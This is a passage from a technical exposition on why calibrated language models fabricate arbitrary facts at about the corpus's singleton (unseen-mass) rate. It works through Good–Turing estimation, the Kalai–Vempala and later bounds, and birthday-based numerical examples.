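Han and colleagues compare estimators with an ideal one that is given the full list of probabilities but not which fact each belongs to. They measure error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their method's worst excess error over the ideal shrinks as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of mentions, while that of a widely used version of Good–Turing shrinks no faster than n^(−1/2). Going from 10,000 mentions to a million would divide their method's excess error by about 22 and Good–Turing's by 10. Their method also consistently beat Good–Turing in experiments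 on English text and census surnames.

These gains concern the whole distribution, and most don't carry over to the unseen mass. The formula assigns a total probability of about f₁/n to facts that never appear, so its estimate differs from Good–Turing's only as much as the fitted number of singletons differs from the actual number. When a domain has many singletons, such as 1,500, that difference should be small, and the plain singleton rate is hard to improve on by a meaningful amount. Smoothing could matter more when there are only two singletons, as for capitals, but Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for all sources.

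### Counting what a model says

Outsiders can't count singletons in a private corpus, but they can repeatedly question the model trained on it and apply the same formulas to its answers.

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems each of nine language models knows. They prompted each model 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems each time. They discarded answers they could not find in Wikipedia or two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then used Efron and Thisted's smoothed estimator to predict how many more theorems would appear in a hundred times as many answers.

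GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 (702 versus 868) but had a higher estimated total (1,189 versus 1,064). Llama 3 70B led on both measures, with 1,432 named and an estimated total of 1,706. Li and colleagues say that models typically express 20–50% of what they know, but in their theorem results the figure is 59% or more for seven of the nine models.

The totals are less reliable than the counts. With 600,000 answers, smoothing has guarantees for every source only up to on the order of ln 600,000, or about 13, times the sample, but Li and colleagues extrapolate to 100 times. The 20 theorems in one answer also aren't independent draws, because a model asked for a list will avoid repeating itself.

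McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, work with a single question. They ask it ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and estimate how many different meanings the model would produce if they kept asking. If k is the number of meanings observed among n answers, the Good–Turing version of the estimate is

kn / (n − N₁).

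Suppose five answers give one date, two give another, and three give a different date each. There are five meanings and three singletons, so the estimate is 50/7, or about 7. The formula divides the number of meanings seen by 1 − N₁/n, which estimates their total probability. That probability equals the share of meanings seen only if all meanings are equally likely, so the estimate tends to be too low when many meanings are rare. It is also undefined when every answer is different, as with the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. In that case, McCabe and colleagues instead use a measure of how similar the answers are.

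The estimated number of meanings can be used to correct semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Semantic entropy calculated from ten answers is usually too low. In tests of five models on four sets of questions, the correction reduced the average squared error by between 31% and 64%, with the value calculated from 100 answers treated as the truth. Used on their own, two estimates of the number of meanings also flagged incorrect answers better than all but one of the other methods that need only the model's text.

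Both results come from sampling the model, so neither estimates the unseen mass of the corpus. For Li and colleagues, an unseen theorem is one that the model can state but hasn't stated yet. A large unseen number therefore indicates more knowledge in the model, whereas a large unseen mass in a corpus means that the model had less to learn from. Li and colleagues also remove false answers before they count, which removes the fabrications that a forecast is meant to predict. McCabe and colleagues keep false answers, but they measure how much a model's answers to one question vary, and a model can give the same wrong date every time.

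Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, make a similar distinction for systems that generate ideas, check them, and retrain on the results. Good–Turing applied to a batch of outputs estimates the chance that the next output will differ from everything in the batch. Such an output may be false, or it may be true but already found in an earlier batch, so the estimate doesn't measure how much remains to be discovered.

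The singleton rate among a model's answers can differ widely from the unseen mass of its corpus. For example, if a person's birthday is missing from the corpus and the model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, ten answers will all be different 88% of the time, giving a singleton rate of 100%. If post-training leads the same model to answer "1 January" every time, the rate will be zero, even though the corpus and its unseen mass are the same.

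## Why a calibrated model fabricates at about the unseen rate

The singleton rate describes only the corpus, so using it to predict how often a model fabricates requires an assumption about the model. Kalai and Vempala assume calibration. They prove that a calibrated model must fabricate arbitrary facts at about the singleton rate or higher, regardless of its architecture or training. Their theorem covers text generated without a prompt, and a later paper extended it to questions and to answers such as "I don't know".

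### What the theorem assumes

The theorem starts from a large set of plausible statements, some true and some false. Sentences with the same meaning count as one statement, such as "Ana was born on 3 March" and "Ana's birthday is 3 March". As before, each document contains at most one statement, and the corpus contains no false ones. Kalai and Vempala allow only one per document to keep the notation simple, though they concede that documents with several facts might in practice make models fabricate less.

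A statement counts as true exactly when the source has some chance of producing it. Das and Srivastava point out in *Innovation* (2026) that this definition oddly counts some correct statements as fabrications. If the source is Wikipedia, a model fabricates whenever it states a fact that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

The theorem also has to rule out lucky guesses. For any particular world, there is a program that states all its facts, including those missing from the corpus, because someone happened to write them in. Kalai and Vempala therefore draw the world at random from a probability distribution over possible worlds, then draw the corpus from that world's source. Their high-probability claims are over both draws.

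The result depends mainly on two conditions on this distribution. The first, sparsity, requires many more false statements than true ones. Let ρ be the ratio of true statements to false ones, which Kalai and Vempala write as e^(−s). Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so ρ is 1/364 for birthdays. If people choose lunch from 1,000 foods and 1,000 places, each lunch has one true description and 999,999 false ones, so ρ is 1/999,999.

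Regularity requires that, given the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing in the next document. Some facts can still be far more common than others. For example, regularity holds if we choose the true statements at random and assign them power-law probabilities in random order.

Birthdays don't quite satisfy regularity. Once the corpus gives Ana's birthday, the other 364 dates for Ana are certainly false, while each date for a person it never mentions still has a 1 in 365 chance of being true. Kalai and Vempala therefore allow the most likely unseen statement to be up to r times as likely as the average one, which multiplies one error term by r. If the 3,000 people in the running example belong to a town of 5,250, r is about 2.3. Regularity fails badly when a reader can infer unseen facts from seen ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine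 and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*.

### Calibration for generated statements

To define calibration for a model that writes text, Kalai and Vempala group together all the statements that the model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the statements' average probability under the source.

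To measure miscalibration, we replace each statement's source probability with the average for its group. We then take the total variation distance between these averaged probabilities and the model's probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose a source prints birthday notices for three people, and the corpus happens to include Ana's and Ben's but not Cara's. Nothing in the corpus then shows that Cara's birthday is 5 May rather than 6 May. Here are three models a developer might train on this corpus.

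| Statement | Source | Calibrated model | In-between model | Model that only repeats the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 3 March (true, seen) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Ben, 9 June (true, seen) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Cara, 5 May (true, unseen) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Cara, 6 May (false, unseen) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Miscalibration** | | **0** | **0.1** | **0.2** |
| **Fabrication rate** | | **10%** | **5%** | **0%** |

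The calibrated model gives Ana and Ben 0.4 each, while the source gives them 0.5 and 0.3, but its average for the pair matches the source's. It splits 0.2 evenly between Cara's two dates, so it states the false one 10% of the time. The in-between model moves half of Cara's probability to Ana and Ben. Each of its four probabilities is then 0.05 away from its group's average, which gives a miscalibration of 0.1. The model that only repeats the corpus never fabricates, and its miscalibration equals the unseen mass.

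If only one false date is possible for Cara, a calibrated model puts half of its unseen probability on the true date. If all 365 dates are possible, it gives each 0.2/365 and fabricates 19.9% of the time, which is almost the whole unseen mass of 20%.

Real models rarely give two statements exactly the same probability, so grouping by exact probability would put each statement in its own group. Calibration would then require the model to match the source perfectly, which no finite corpus makes possible. Kalai and Vempala therefore group statements with similar probabilities, using bins that each hold about the same share of the model's output. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, instead use bins in which the highest probability is about 11% above the lowest, and they report that the choice of bins made no visible difference. The bound holds for any grouping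 that depends only on the model's probabilities.

Calibration over individual words is not enough for the theorem. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated in that sense, but Kalai and Vempala note that they mostly produced gibberish, so fabricated facts were not a major problem. Calibration over meanings is much harder to measure, because one would have to add up the probabilities of every wording of each statement.

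Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured a form of calibration for questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then checked how often that answer was correct. On four sets of questions, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning each broke the calibration.

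Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why base models are well calibrated. If a model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence would reduce its training loss, and pretraining should make such easy improvements. Their results support the theorem's premise for base models, although they check only the most common answer to each question, while the theorem concerns the model's probabilities for all statements.

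### The bound and its proof

Let n be the number of documents and γ the chance of failure we accept. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3ρ/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ) / n).

The fabrication rate here is a share of all the documents the model generates, and the setup has no abstentions.

The proof draws the corpus first and then draws a world from those that could have produced it. This gives the same joint distribution as drawing the world first and then the corpus. Because the model depends only on the corpus, its probabilities are fixed before the draw of the world determines which unseen statements are true.

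U is the set of unseen statements. It now includes false ones, which add nothing to the unseen mass p(U). The model generates an unseen statement with probability g(U), and q is the source's distribution averaged within the model's groups. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between g and q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of statements. So g(U) is at least q(U) minus the miscalibration, and a calibrated model must put probability q(U) on unseen statements.

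Averaging may have made q(U) smaller than p(U), because a group can contain both seen and unseen statements. Within a group, averaging shifts probability from unseen statements to seen ones, and each seen statement gains at most the average probability of the unseen statements. By regularity, the expected probability of any unseen statement is at most 1/|U|, where |U| is the number of unseen statements. The expected reduction in unseen probability is therefore at most the number of seen statements divided by |U|, which is at most ρ.

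It remains to show that nearly all of g(U) falls on false statements. Under regularity, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and sparsity keeps that probability at or below ρ. So on average, at most a fraction ρ of g(U) falls on true statements, however the model divides it among the unseen statements.

These steps show that the fabrication rate falls below the unseen mass minus miscalibration by at most 2ρ on average. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/c times its average with probability at most c. Kalai and Vempala set c = 2γ/3, which bounds the shortfall by 2ρ ÷ (2γ/3) = 3ρ/γ, except with probability at most 2γ/3. They use the remaining γ/3 for the Good–Turing step from the unseen mass to the singleton rate, which produces the square root.

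In the running example, with 10,000 mentions and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 5.4 percentage points, and with a million mentions it would be 0.5. Miao and Kearns call the last two terms negligible for realistic amounts of data, which is fair for the square root but not always for 3ρ/γ, which doesn't depend on the amount of data. For birthdays, 3ρ/γ is 16 points, more than the 15% singleton rate, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For lunches with a million possible descriptions, it is 0.006 points.

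The birthday guarantee is vacuous mainly because Markov's inequality is loose. The average shortfall is at most 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and 1.3 points if we allow for r. So 15% is a reasonable minimum fabrication rate to expect from a calibrated model, even though this theorem doesn't guarantee it with 95% confidence.

### How much a calibrated model can fabricate

Kalai and Vempala also show that calibration alone doesn't require a much higher rate. They describe an algorithm that computes the singleton rate, spreads that much probability evenly over all unseen statements, and spreads the rest evenly over the statements in the corpus. In the running example, 15% of its output would be unseen statements, and each of the 3,000 known birthdays would get about 0.028%.

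Its fabrication rate can't exceed the singleton rate of 15%, because everything else it generates comes from the corpus. It has at most two groups of statements, so its miscalibration is at most the difference between the singleton rate and the true unseen mass. That difference is below 6.3 percentage points with 95% confidence and is typically about half a point. The model is therefore nearly calibrated, but it is a poor language model because it mentions a celebrity no more often than someone who appears in one obituary.

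A calibrated model can also do much worse. If a model generates every combination of person and date with equal probability, all its statements form one group, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong 364 times out of 365. The singleton rate is therefore a lower bound on the fabrication rate. Using it as a forecast also requires assuming that the model accurately reproduces the facts in its corpus.

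### Forecasts for different types of fact

Kalai and Vempala extend the bound to each type of fact in a corpus separately, with its own singleton rate and miscalibration. If the guarantee has to hold for k types at once, the types must share the permitted chance of failure. This multiplies the ρ term by k and changes the logarithm to ln(6k/γ). With ten types, the square-root term in the running example would rise from 5.4 to 6.5 points.

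The formula divides each type's singletons by the number of documents in the whole corpus, so it bounds the share of all the model's output that consists of, say, false birthdays. If the 10,000 birthday mentions are part of a corpus of a million documents, the 1,500 singletons give a rate of 0.15%, which is smaller than the square-root term of about half a percentage point.

For a forecast by domain, it is better to treat the 10,000 birthday documents as a separate corpus. They are still independent draws, now from the source's birthday documents, and the proof works with n = 10,000 as long as the other documents contain no clues about the missing birthdays. The forecast is then that at least about 15% of a calibrated model's statements about birthdays will be false. The model has to be calibrated on birthdays, since a model that is well calibrated overall could still be poorly calibrated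 in one domain.

Kalai and Vempala expect very different results for lunches and references. They imagine that half of all posts about who ate what, when and where appear exactly once, in which case a calibrated model would fabricate about half of its statements of this kind. The figure is an illustration rather than a count, but a high figure is plausible because developers remove duplicates from their corpora and because many posts and public meeting notes contain unremarkable facts that nobody repeats.

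They saw little statistical need for models to fabricate references, which typically appear in many places, except perhaps for papers published in the last day or so. They suggested that chatbots might invent references because their parameters lack the capacity to store titles along with everything else.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, formalize this suggestion. They consider a model that has seen every fact in training and must tell facts from falsehoods with limited memory. If facts are rare among plausible statements, accepting every fact while also accepting a fraction ε of the falsehoods takes about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Reducing ε to 1% takes 6.6 bits per fact, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 3.3.

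A model with too little memory to store all the facts minimises the standard training loss by giving equally high confidence to all the facts and some of the falsehoods. Forgetting some facts, or being unsure about everything, would produce a higher loss. Guo and Li found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books. A model may therefore fabricate in a domain that its corpus covers completely, and the singleton rate would not predict it.

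### Fabrication without calibration

Post-training often makes a model less calibrated. Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration avoids fabrication only if the model also stops generating unseen statements, which are those absent from its corpus. They call the probability that a model generates an unseen statement its innovation rate. Since the corpus contains only truths, every fabrication is an unseen statement, so the fabrication rate can't be higher than the innovation rate.

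It also can't be much lower. Let K be the largest number of true statements that any possible world contains. Das and Srivastava need sparsity and only half of regularity, namely that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Then, for any γ larger than K/|U|, with probability at least 1 − γ,

fabrication rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (γ|U|)).

Each unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|, so on average at most that fraction of the innovation rate falls on true statements. Markov's inequality again turns this limit on the average into a bound that holds with a given confidence, which is why the bound is called "Markov-style". The confidence can't reach 100%, because a model could put all its probability for unseen statements on a single one that happens to be true.

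For birthdays, K/|U| is about 1/364, and at 95% confidence the factor in brackets is 0.945. A model with an innovation rate of 15% must therefore fabricate at least 14.2% of the time. Kalai and Vempala's bound gives no guarantee here because it subtracts a fixed 16 percentage points, however little probability the model gives to unseen statements. Das and Srivastava's bound subtracts only 5.5% of that probability.

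The new formula has no miscalibration term. The earlier bound subtracts miscalibration to allow for the worst case, in which all of it comes from moving probability from unseen statements to seen ones, as in the model that only repeats the corpus. A model that mentions Ana too often and Ben too rarely may also be badly miscalibrated, but this doesn't reduce its fabrication rate.

The drawback is that innovation is a property of the trained model. A developer can estimate it by generating text and looking for each statement in the corpus, but only after paying for the training. A forecast from the corpus alone has to connect innovation to the unseen mass, and here Das and Srivastava's result is weak. With sparsity alone, they prove that

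innovation rate ≥ unseen mass / (K + 1) − miscalibration.

The division by K + 1 covers the case where one unseen statement shares a group with K seen ones and averaging leaves it only 1/(K + 1) of its probability. For a town of 5,250 people, it reduces an unseen mass of 15% to 0.003%. Kalai and Vempala also have a bound that doesn't need the second half of regularity, but its error term grows in proportion to the corpus and is already far above 100% in the running example. So Das and Srivastava show that a larger n doesn't by itself make the guarantee disappear, but to get a useful number, we still have to assume that unseen statements have equal expected probabilities.

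In small experiments, they trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the one to six words before it. The innovation rate closely followed the rate at which a human and four language models rejected the output. However, the judges decided whether each text was a review, which tests plausibility more than truth.

### The cost of only repeating the corpus

In this framework, a model that copies out random documents from its corpus never fabricates. Kalai and Vempala also describe changing a model so that it outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise writes as before. The changed model fabricates less than 1% of the time, yet its average loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. A model therefore doesn't have to fabricate to predict text with a low loss, which is one reason they base the theorem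 on calibration.

Copying reduces breadth, the range of valid things a model can produce. A separate line of theory studies this loss for languages, defined as infinite sets of valid strings. A learner is given a list of possible languages and examples from one of them, without being told which, and has to produce new valid strings. Suppose every example is a multiple of 4. Producing all even numbers will lead to errors if the language is the multiples of 4, but producing only multiples of 4 will miss half the language if it is the even numbers.

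With only these two candidates, the learner can start with multiples of 4 and wait, because a number such as 6 will eventually appear if the language is the even numbers. For many infinite lists, the learner can't settle the question however long it waits. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for most lists, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, can't both avoid invalid strings and cover all the valid ones. A learner can do both if it also sees examples of invalid strings, which post-training can supply.

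*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) describes earlier work showing that a learner can eventually stop making errors and still produce half of any language on the list. Half is the best possible guarantee, since the examples may already include the rest. Under a stricter measure that penalises large gaps anywhere in the language, the best guarantee falls to zero for some lists.

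Allowing more errors doesn't necessarily increase breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study uncountable collections of languages. For any error rate above zero and any breadth up to a half, they construct a collection for which a learner can achieve both but can't make fewer errors, and can't gain breadth by making more.

Arbitrary facts are even harder to infer because they follow no pattern. A model that guessed missing birthdays to gain breadth would make about 364 false statements for every new true one.

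## The bound for questions and answers

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers text generated without a prompt, and in their setup every document makes a claim. Users mostly ask questions, and a model can reply "I don't know". In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to this case. They show that generating valid answers is at least as hard as telling valid answers from false ones, and that training on a corpus doesn't help a model tell them apart when the corpus omits the relevant fact.

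In this setup, questions come from a fixed distribution, in which a question about a celebrity's birthday is more likely than one about a stranger's. Each question has a set of plausible answers. The correct answer and "I don't know" are valid, and all the others are errors. The corpus consists of question–answer pairs whose questions come from the same distribution, and none of its answers are false. The error rate is the probability that the model gives a false answer to the next question, so the denominator includes questions on which the model abstains.

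### A language model as a classifier

Kalai and colleagues define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items pair a question with the source's answer, and the other half pair a question with a false answer chosen uniformly at random. A classifier has to label each pair valid or invalid, and one that guesses will mislabel half of them.

Any language model can classify answers as valid or invalid, because we can compute the probability it assigns to each one. Let F be the smallest number of false answers to any question. We label an answer valid if its probability is above 1/F, and invalid otherwise. For birthday questions, F is 364, so the threshold is about 0.27%. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates gives each date slightly less than that, so we label every date invalid.

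Let V be the largest number of valid answers that any question has. Theorem 1 in the paper states that for any model,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/F − δ,

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. The V/F term allows for lucky guesses, since a model can hardly go wrong when most plausible answers are valid. For birthdays it is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

Suppose the unseen mass in the running example is 15%. A model gives the correct date for everyone in its corpus and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for everyone else. As a classifier, it makes no mistakes about people in the corpus. For the others it rejects every date, so it is right about the false dates and wrong about the true ones. It therefore misclassifies half of that 15% of items, or 7.5% of the total. Here δ is zero, so the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 15% − 0.5%, or 14.5%, for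 the model's answers. Their actual error rate is 15% × 364/365, just under 15%.

The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. The classifier accepts a false answer only if the model gives that answer a probability above 1/F. That answer makes up at most 1/(2F) of the test items for its question, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

The classifier can also reject a correct answer. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1/F or less to 15% of the source's answers. These answers are 7.5% of the test items, and the classifier gets them all wrong. If δ is zero, the model must also generate low-probability answers 15% of the time. Each question has at most V valid answers, and each low-probability answer has a probability of at most 1/F, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most V/F. The rest of the 15% must be false answers.

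Theorem 1 applies to errors of every kind, and it allows a model to make very few of them when the classification problem is easy. Modern models rarely misspell words, for example, because spelling follows rules that a classifier can learn from examples. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Adam Kalai gave at MIT, uses the VC dimension to explain why birthdays are harder to learn. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that a family of rules can label in every possible pattern, and a family with a high VC dimension may need many examples. If a rule can assign any date to any person, the VC dimension grows with the number of people.

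### What δ measures and why training keeps it small

To calculate δ, we take all question–answer pairs to which the model gives a probability above 1/F. δ is the absolute difference between the probability that the model generates an answer from this set and the probability that the source does.

This requirement is weaker than the calibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which compares the model with the source in every group of equally probable statements. Here only one total has to match. Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor can easily estimate δ by comparing the shares of source answers and generated answers that are above the threshold. The source answers should come from text the model wasn't trained on, because memorised answers would make b look too high.

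Horokh and Rizzo check that Theorem 1 is consistent with some models that never make errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" has an error rate of zero, but its δ is close to 1 if the source usually gives a substantive answer. A model that picks at random from all valid statements also makes no errors, and its δ is zero. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model is a perfect classifier. However, it would have to include facts missing from its corpus, which no training method can supply except by luck.

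Pretraining keeps δ small because of the quantity it minimises, the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the source's answer. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all answers above the threshold by 1 + t and rescale so that everything still adds up to 1. In the case without prompts, the loss changes by

ln(1 + ta) − b ln(1 + t).

For small t this is about (a − b)t. If a is 90% and b is 80%, the model is overconfident, and a slightly negative t reduces the loss. If a is smaller than b, a slightly positive t reduces it. So the loss can be at a minimum only if a equals b, which means δ is zero. The same holds with prompts if we rescale the probabilities for each question.

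The pressure is weak when δ is already small. With a at 90% and b at 80%, the best adjustment saves about 0.06 bits per answer. With a at 81% and b still at 80%, it saves less than 0.0005 bits. So we should expect a well-trained base model to have a small but nonzero δ.

The argument also assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. A model that writes one token at a time may not be, because it may have to change the probability of the first token according to how confident the finished answer will be. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for the kind of calibration they study, a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain type would reduce its loss. They conjecture that base models learn these adjustments when they can easily predict, before starting to write, how likely each answer is. Their proofs support this only in part, though their experiments agree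 with it. Easy prediction is plausible for a birthday, which takes only a few tokens, but less so for an answer that follows a page of reasoning.

The loss in this argument is the average over new text from the source. Training too long on the same small corpus can reduce the loss on that corpus while increasing it on new text, and then δ need not be small.

A large δ doesn't necessarily mean fewer fabrications. Suppose we change the model in the running example so that it answers "1 January" with complete confidence for everyone missing from the corpus. On average, it still gets 364 out of 365 of these birthdays wrong, so its overall error rate stays just under 15%. But δ rises to about 15%, and the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. Das and Srivastava avoid this weakness for unprompted text by measuring how often the model makes statements that are not in its corpus.

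### Why no classifier beats chance on missing facts

Kalai and colleagues connect Theorem 1 to the singleton rate with an Arbitrary Facts model, in which each correct answer is drawn uniformly at random and independently of the others. Each time a question comes up, the source gives the correct answer with a fixed probability, which can differ between questions, and otherwise gives "I don't know". Each answer can be written in only one way, such as a birthday in the format DD-MM.

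A question is a singleton if exactly one of its appearances in the corpus has a substantive answer, no matter how many others are abstentions ("I don't know"). The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the total number of question–answer pairs, including abstentions. For example, if a corpus has 10,000 pairs, including 2,000 abstentions, and 1,200 questions are singletons, the singleton rate is 12%.

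This rate estimates the probability that the next pair gives a substantive answer to a question the corpus never answered. The proof treats all abstentions as repeats of one item. This changes the number of singletons by at most one, so the usual Good–Turing margins still apply with slightly larger constants. The running example has no abstentions, and its singleton rate is still 15%.

The central step, as in Kalai and Vempala's proof, is to change the order of events. If the corpus never gives Finn's birthday, training doesn't depend on that date, so the probabilities stay the same if we suppose that the date is drawn after the model is trained.

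By then the classifier has accepted some of the 365 dates for Finn and rejected the others. The true date is equally likely to be any of the 365. This table shows how often the classifier is wrong, depending on how many dates it accepts.

| Dates accepted for Finn | Chance of rejecting the true date | Average share of false dates accepted | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 50% |
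| 73 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| All 365 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

If the classifier accepts m dates out of R, it rejects the true date with probability 1 − m/R and accepts a fraction m/R of the false dates on average. True and false answers each make up half the test, so the expected misclassification rate is ½(1 − m/R + m/R) = ½ for every m. No choice of dates does better than guessing, whatever the model's architecture or training method.

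The classifier therefore gets at least half of the unseen mass wrong on average. Theorem 1 doubles this bound, which gives the whole unseen mass, and the singleton rate estimates that mass.

Any date the model gives for Finn will almost certainly be wrong, so it can avoid fabricating only by abstaining. If it abstained for everyone missing from the corpus and answered every other question correctly, δ would equal the 15% unseen mass, and the bound would be zero.

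These are averages, and a particular model could do better by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sum of many small independent quantities rarely strays far from its average, which limits how much better the model is likely to do. The quantities here are small enough because a common question rarely goes unanswered in the whole corpus. With 10,000 pairs, the chance is more than 99% that no one missing from the corpus accounts for more than 0.15% of the birthday mentions.

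Theorem 2 puts these steps together. Let n be the number of question–answer pairs. In the Arbitrary Facts model, with probability at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model with

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/F − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ.

The 2 in 2/F is V, because each question has two valid answers, the correct one and "I don't know". For birthdays this term is half a percentage point, but the corresponding term in Kalai and Vempala's bound was 16 points at the lower confidence of 95%. The improvement comes from assuming that answers to different questions are independent, so the proof can use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the much looser Markov's inequality.

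The theorem's other half gives an upper limit. Let L be the largest number of false answers that any question has. There is an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model and, with probability at least 99%, achieves

error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(L + 1) + 13/√n.

The algorithm memorises every answer in the corpus. For each remaining question, it abstains exactly as often as the source would and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random. Gaps in the corpus therefore don't force a calibrated model's error rate much above the singleton rate. The algorithm only shows that such a model exists, since it must be given the source's abstention rate for each question.

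### How much data the guarantee needs

The lower bound guarantees nothing for the running example. With 10,000 mentions, the sampling term (35 + 6 ln n)/√n is (35 + 55.3)/100, or about 0.90. Subtracting 90 percentage points from the 15% singleton rate gives a negative number, and even a singleton rate of 90% would not make the bound positive. The table shows how the bound changes in larger corpora if the singleton rate stays at 15% and δ is zero.

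| Birthday mentions | Sampling term | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Upper limit for the memorising algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none | 28.0% |
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none | 19.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 2.7% | 16.3% |
| 10 million | 4.2 points | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 13.0% | 15.1% |

The guarantee rises above zero only at about 640,000 mentions. At 100 million it is 13%, fairly close to the singleton rate of 15%. The table overstates the guarantee for large corpora because it holds this rate fixed, whereas the singleton rate of a given domain normally falls as the corpus grows. A domain with 100 million mentions and a rate of 15% would have 15 million singletons, so it would have to contain far more people than the running example.

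Much of the sampling term comes from rounding up in the proof. To get a short formula, Kalai and colleagues replace the Good–Turing margin and the allowance for lucky guesses with a single larger term. Kept separate, the two come to 12 and 14 points with 10,000 mentions, a total of about 25 instead of 90. The guarantee would then rise above zero at about 33,000 mentions, but it would still be vacuous for the running example.

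The estimate itself needs much less data. With 10,000 mentions, the singleton rate typically differs from the unseen mass by about half a percentage point. The expected error rate of a calibrated model is at least the expected unseen mass minus 2/F, which is about 14.5% here. The sampling term has to be large because it covers rare, unrepresentative samples from every possible source, and most corpora won't be that unrepresentative. For a domain with a few thousand mentions, we can reasonably use 15% as an estimate of the minimum, but we can't cite Theorem 2 as proof.

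Combining small domains doesn't solve this problem. If the 10,000 birthday mentions are part of 100 million mentions from many domains, the theorem may guarantee a minimum error rate for the whole collection, but a model could still make far fewer errors about birthdays and more about everything else.

The bound also depends on the number of possible answers. F is the number of false answers to the question that has the fewest, so if the collection contains even one yes-or-no question, 2/F equals 2 and the bound guarantees nothing. With a singleton rate of 15%, every question needs at least 14 false answers for the theorem to guarantee any errors, however large the corpus. This is partly a limitation of the proof. A model that never abstains will, on average, wrongly answer half of the yes-or-no questions missing from its corpus, so with an unseen mass of 15% we would expect an error rate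 of at least 7.5%. It makes sense to count yes-or-no questions separately from questions about dates or names.

### Errors that the singleton rate leaves out

The algorithm in the second half of Theorem 2 reproduces every answer in its corpus. Real models don't, so the singleton rate is closer to a minimum for the total error rate than to a forecast of it. Guo and Li's work on limited memory, for example, shows that a model can fabricate in a domain that its corpus covers completely.

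A model may also be too simple for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives them the same completions. If the two prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Even if the corpus contained each sentence a thousand times, making the singleton rate zero, the error rate would be the same.

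Some questions have answers that no practical computation can find. If a question asks for the decryption of a securely encrypted message, no efficient classifier can distinguish valid answers from false ones. Theorem 1 then implies that a calibrated model answering such questions will almost always be wrong, even if its corpus fully describes the encryption method.

False statements in the corpus are another source of error. The theorems assume there are none, but real corpora contain plenty, and base models repeat some of them. If several websites copy the same wrong birthday, that date appears in the counts as a well-documented fact. The model will then probably give the wrong date, and the singleton rate will be lower than if the websites had not mentioned the person.

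Longer answers give more opportunities for error. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. If a biography states ten facts and each has an independent 15% chance of being false, the biography has about an 80% chance of containing an error. We therefore need to convert a singleton rate for individual facts before comparing it with an error rate for whole responses.

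Finally, users may not ask questions in the same proportions as the corpus answers them. Such mismatches can increase errors, as Kalai and colleagues expect. Trick questions, such as whether a pound of lead weighs more than a pound of feathers, may be rare in the corpus and cause some models to answer wrongly. A test that asks about obscure people as often as celebrities would also produce more fabrications.

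But a mismatch can also reduce errors. If users ask only about the 750 people whom the running example's corpus mentions at least four times, gaps in the corpus need not cause any fabrications, and the 15% minimum no longer applies.

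## Experiments that set the singleton rate by hand

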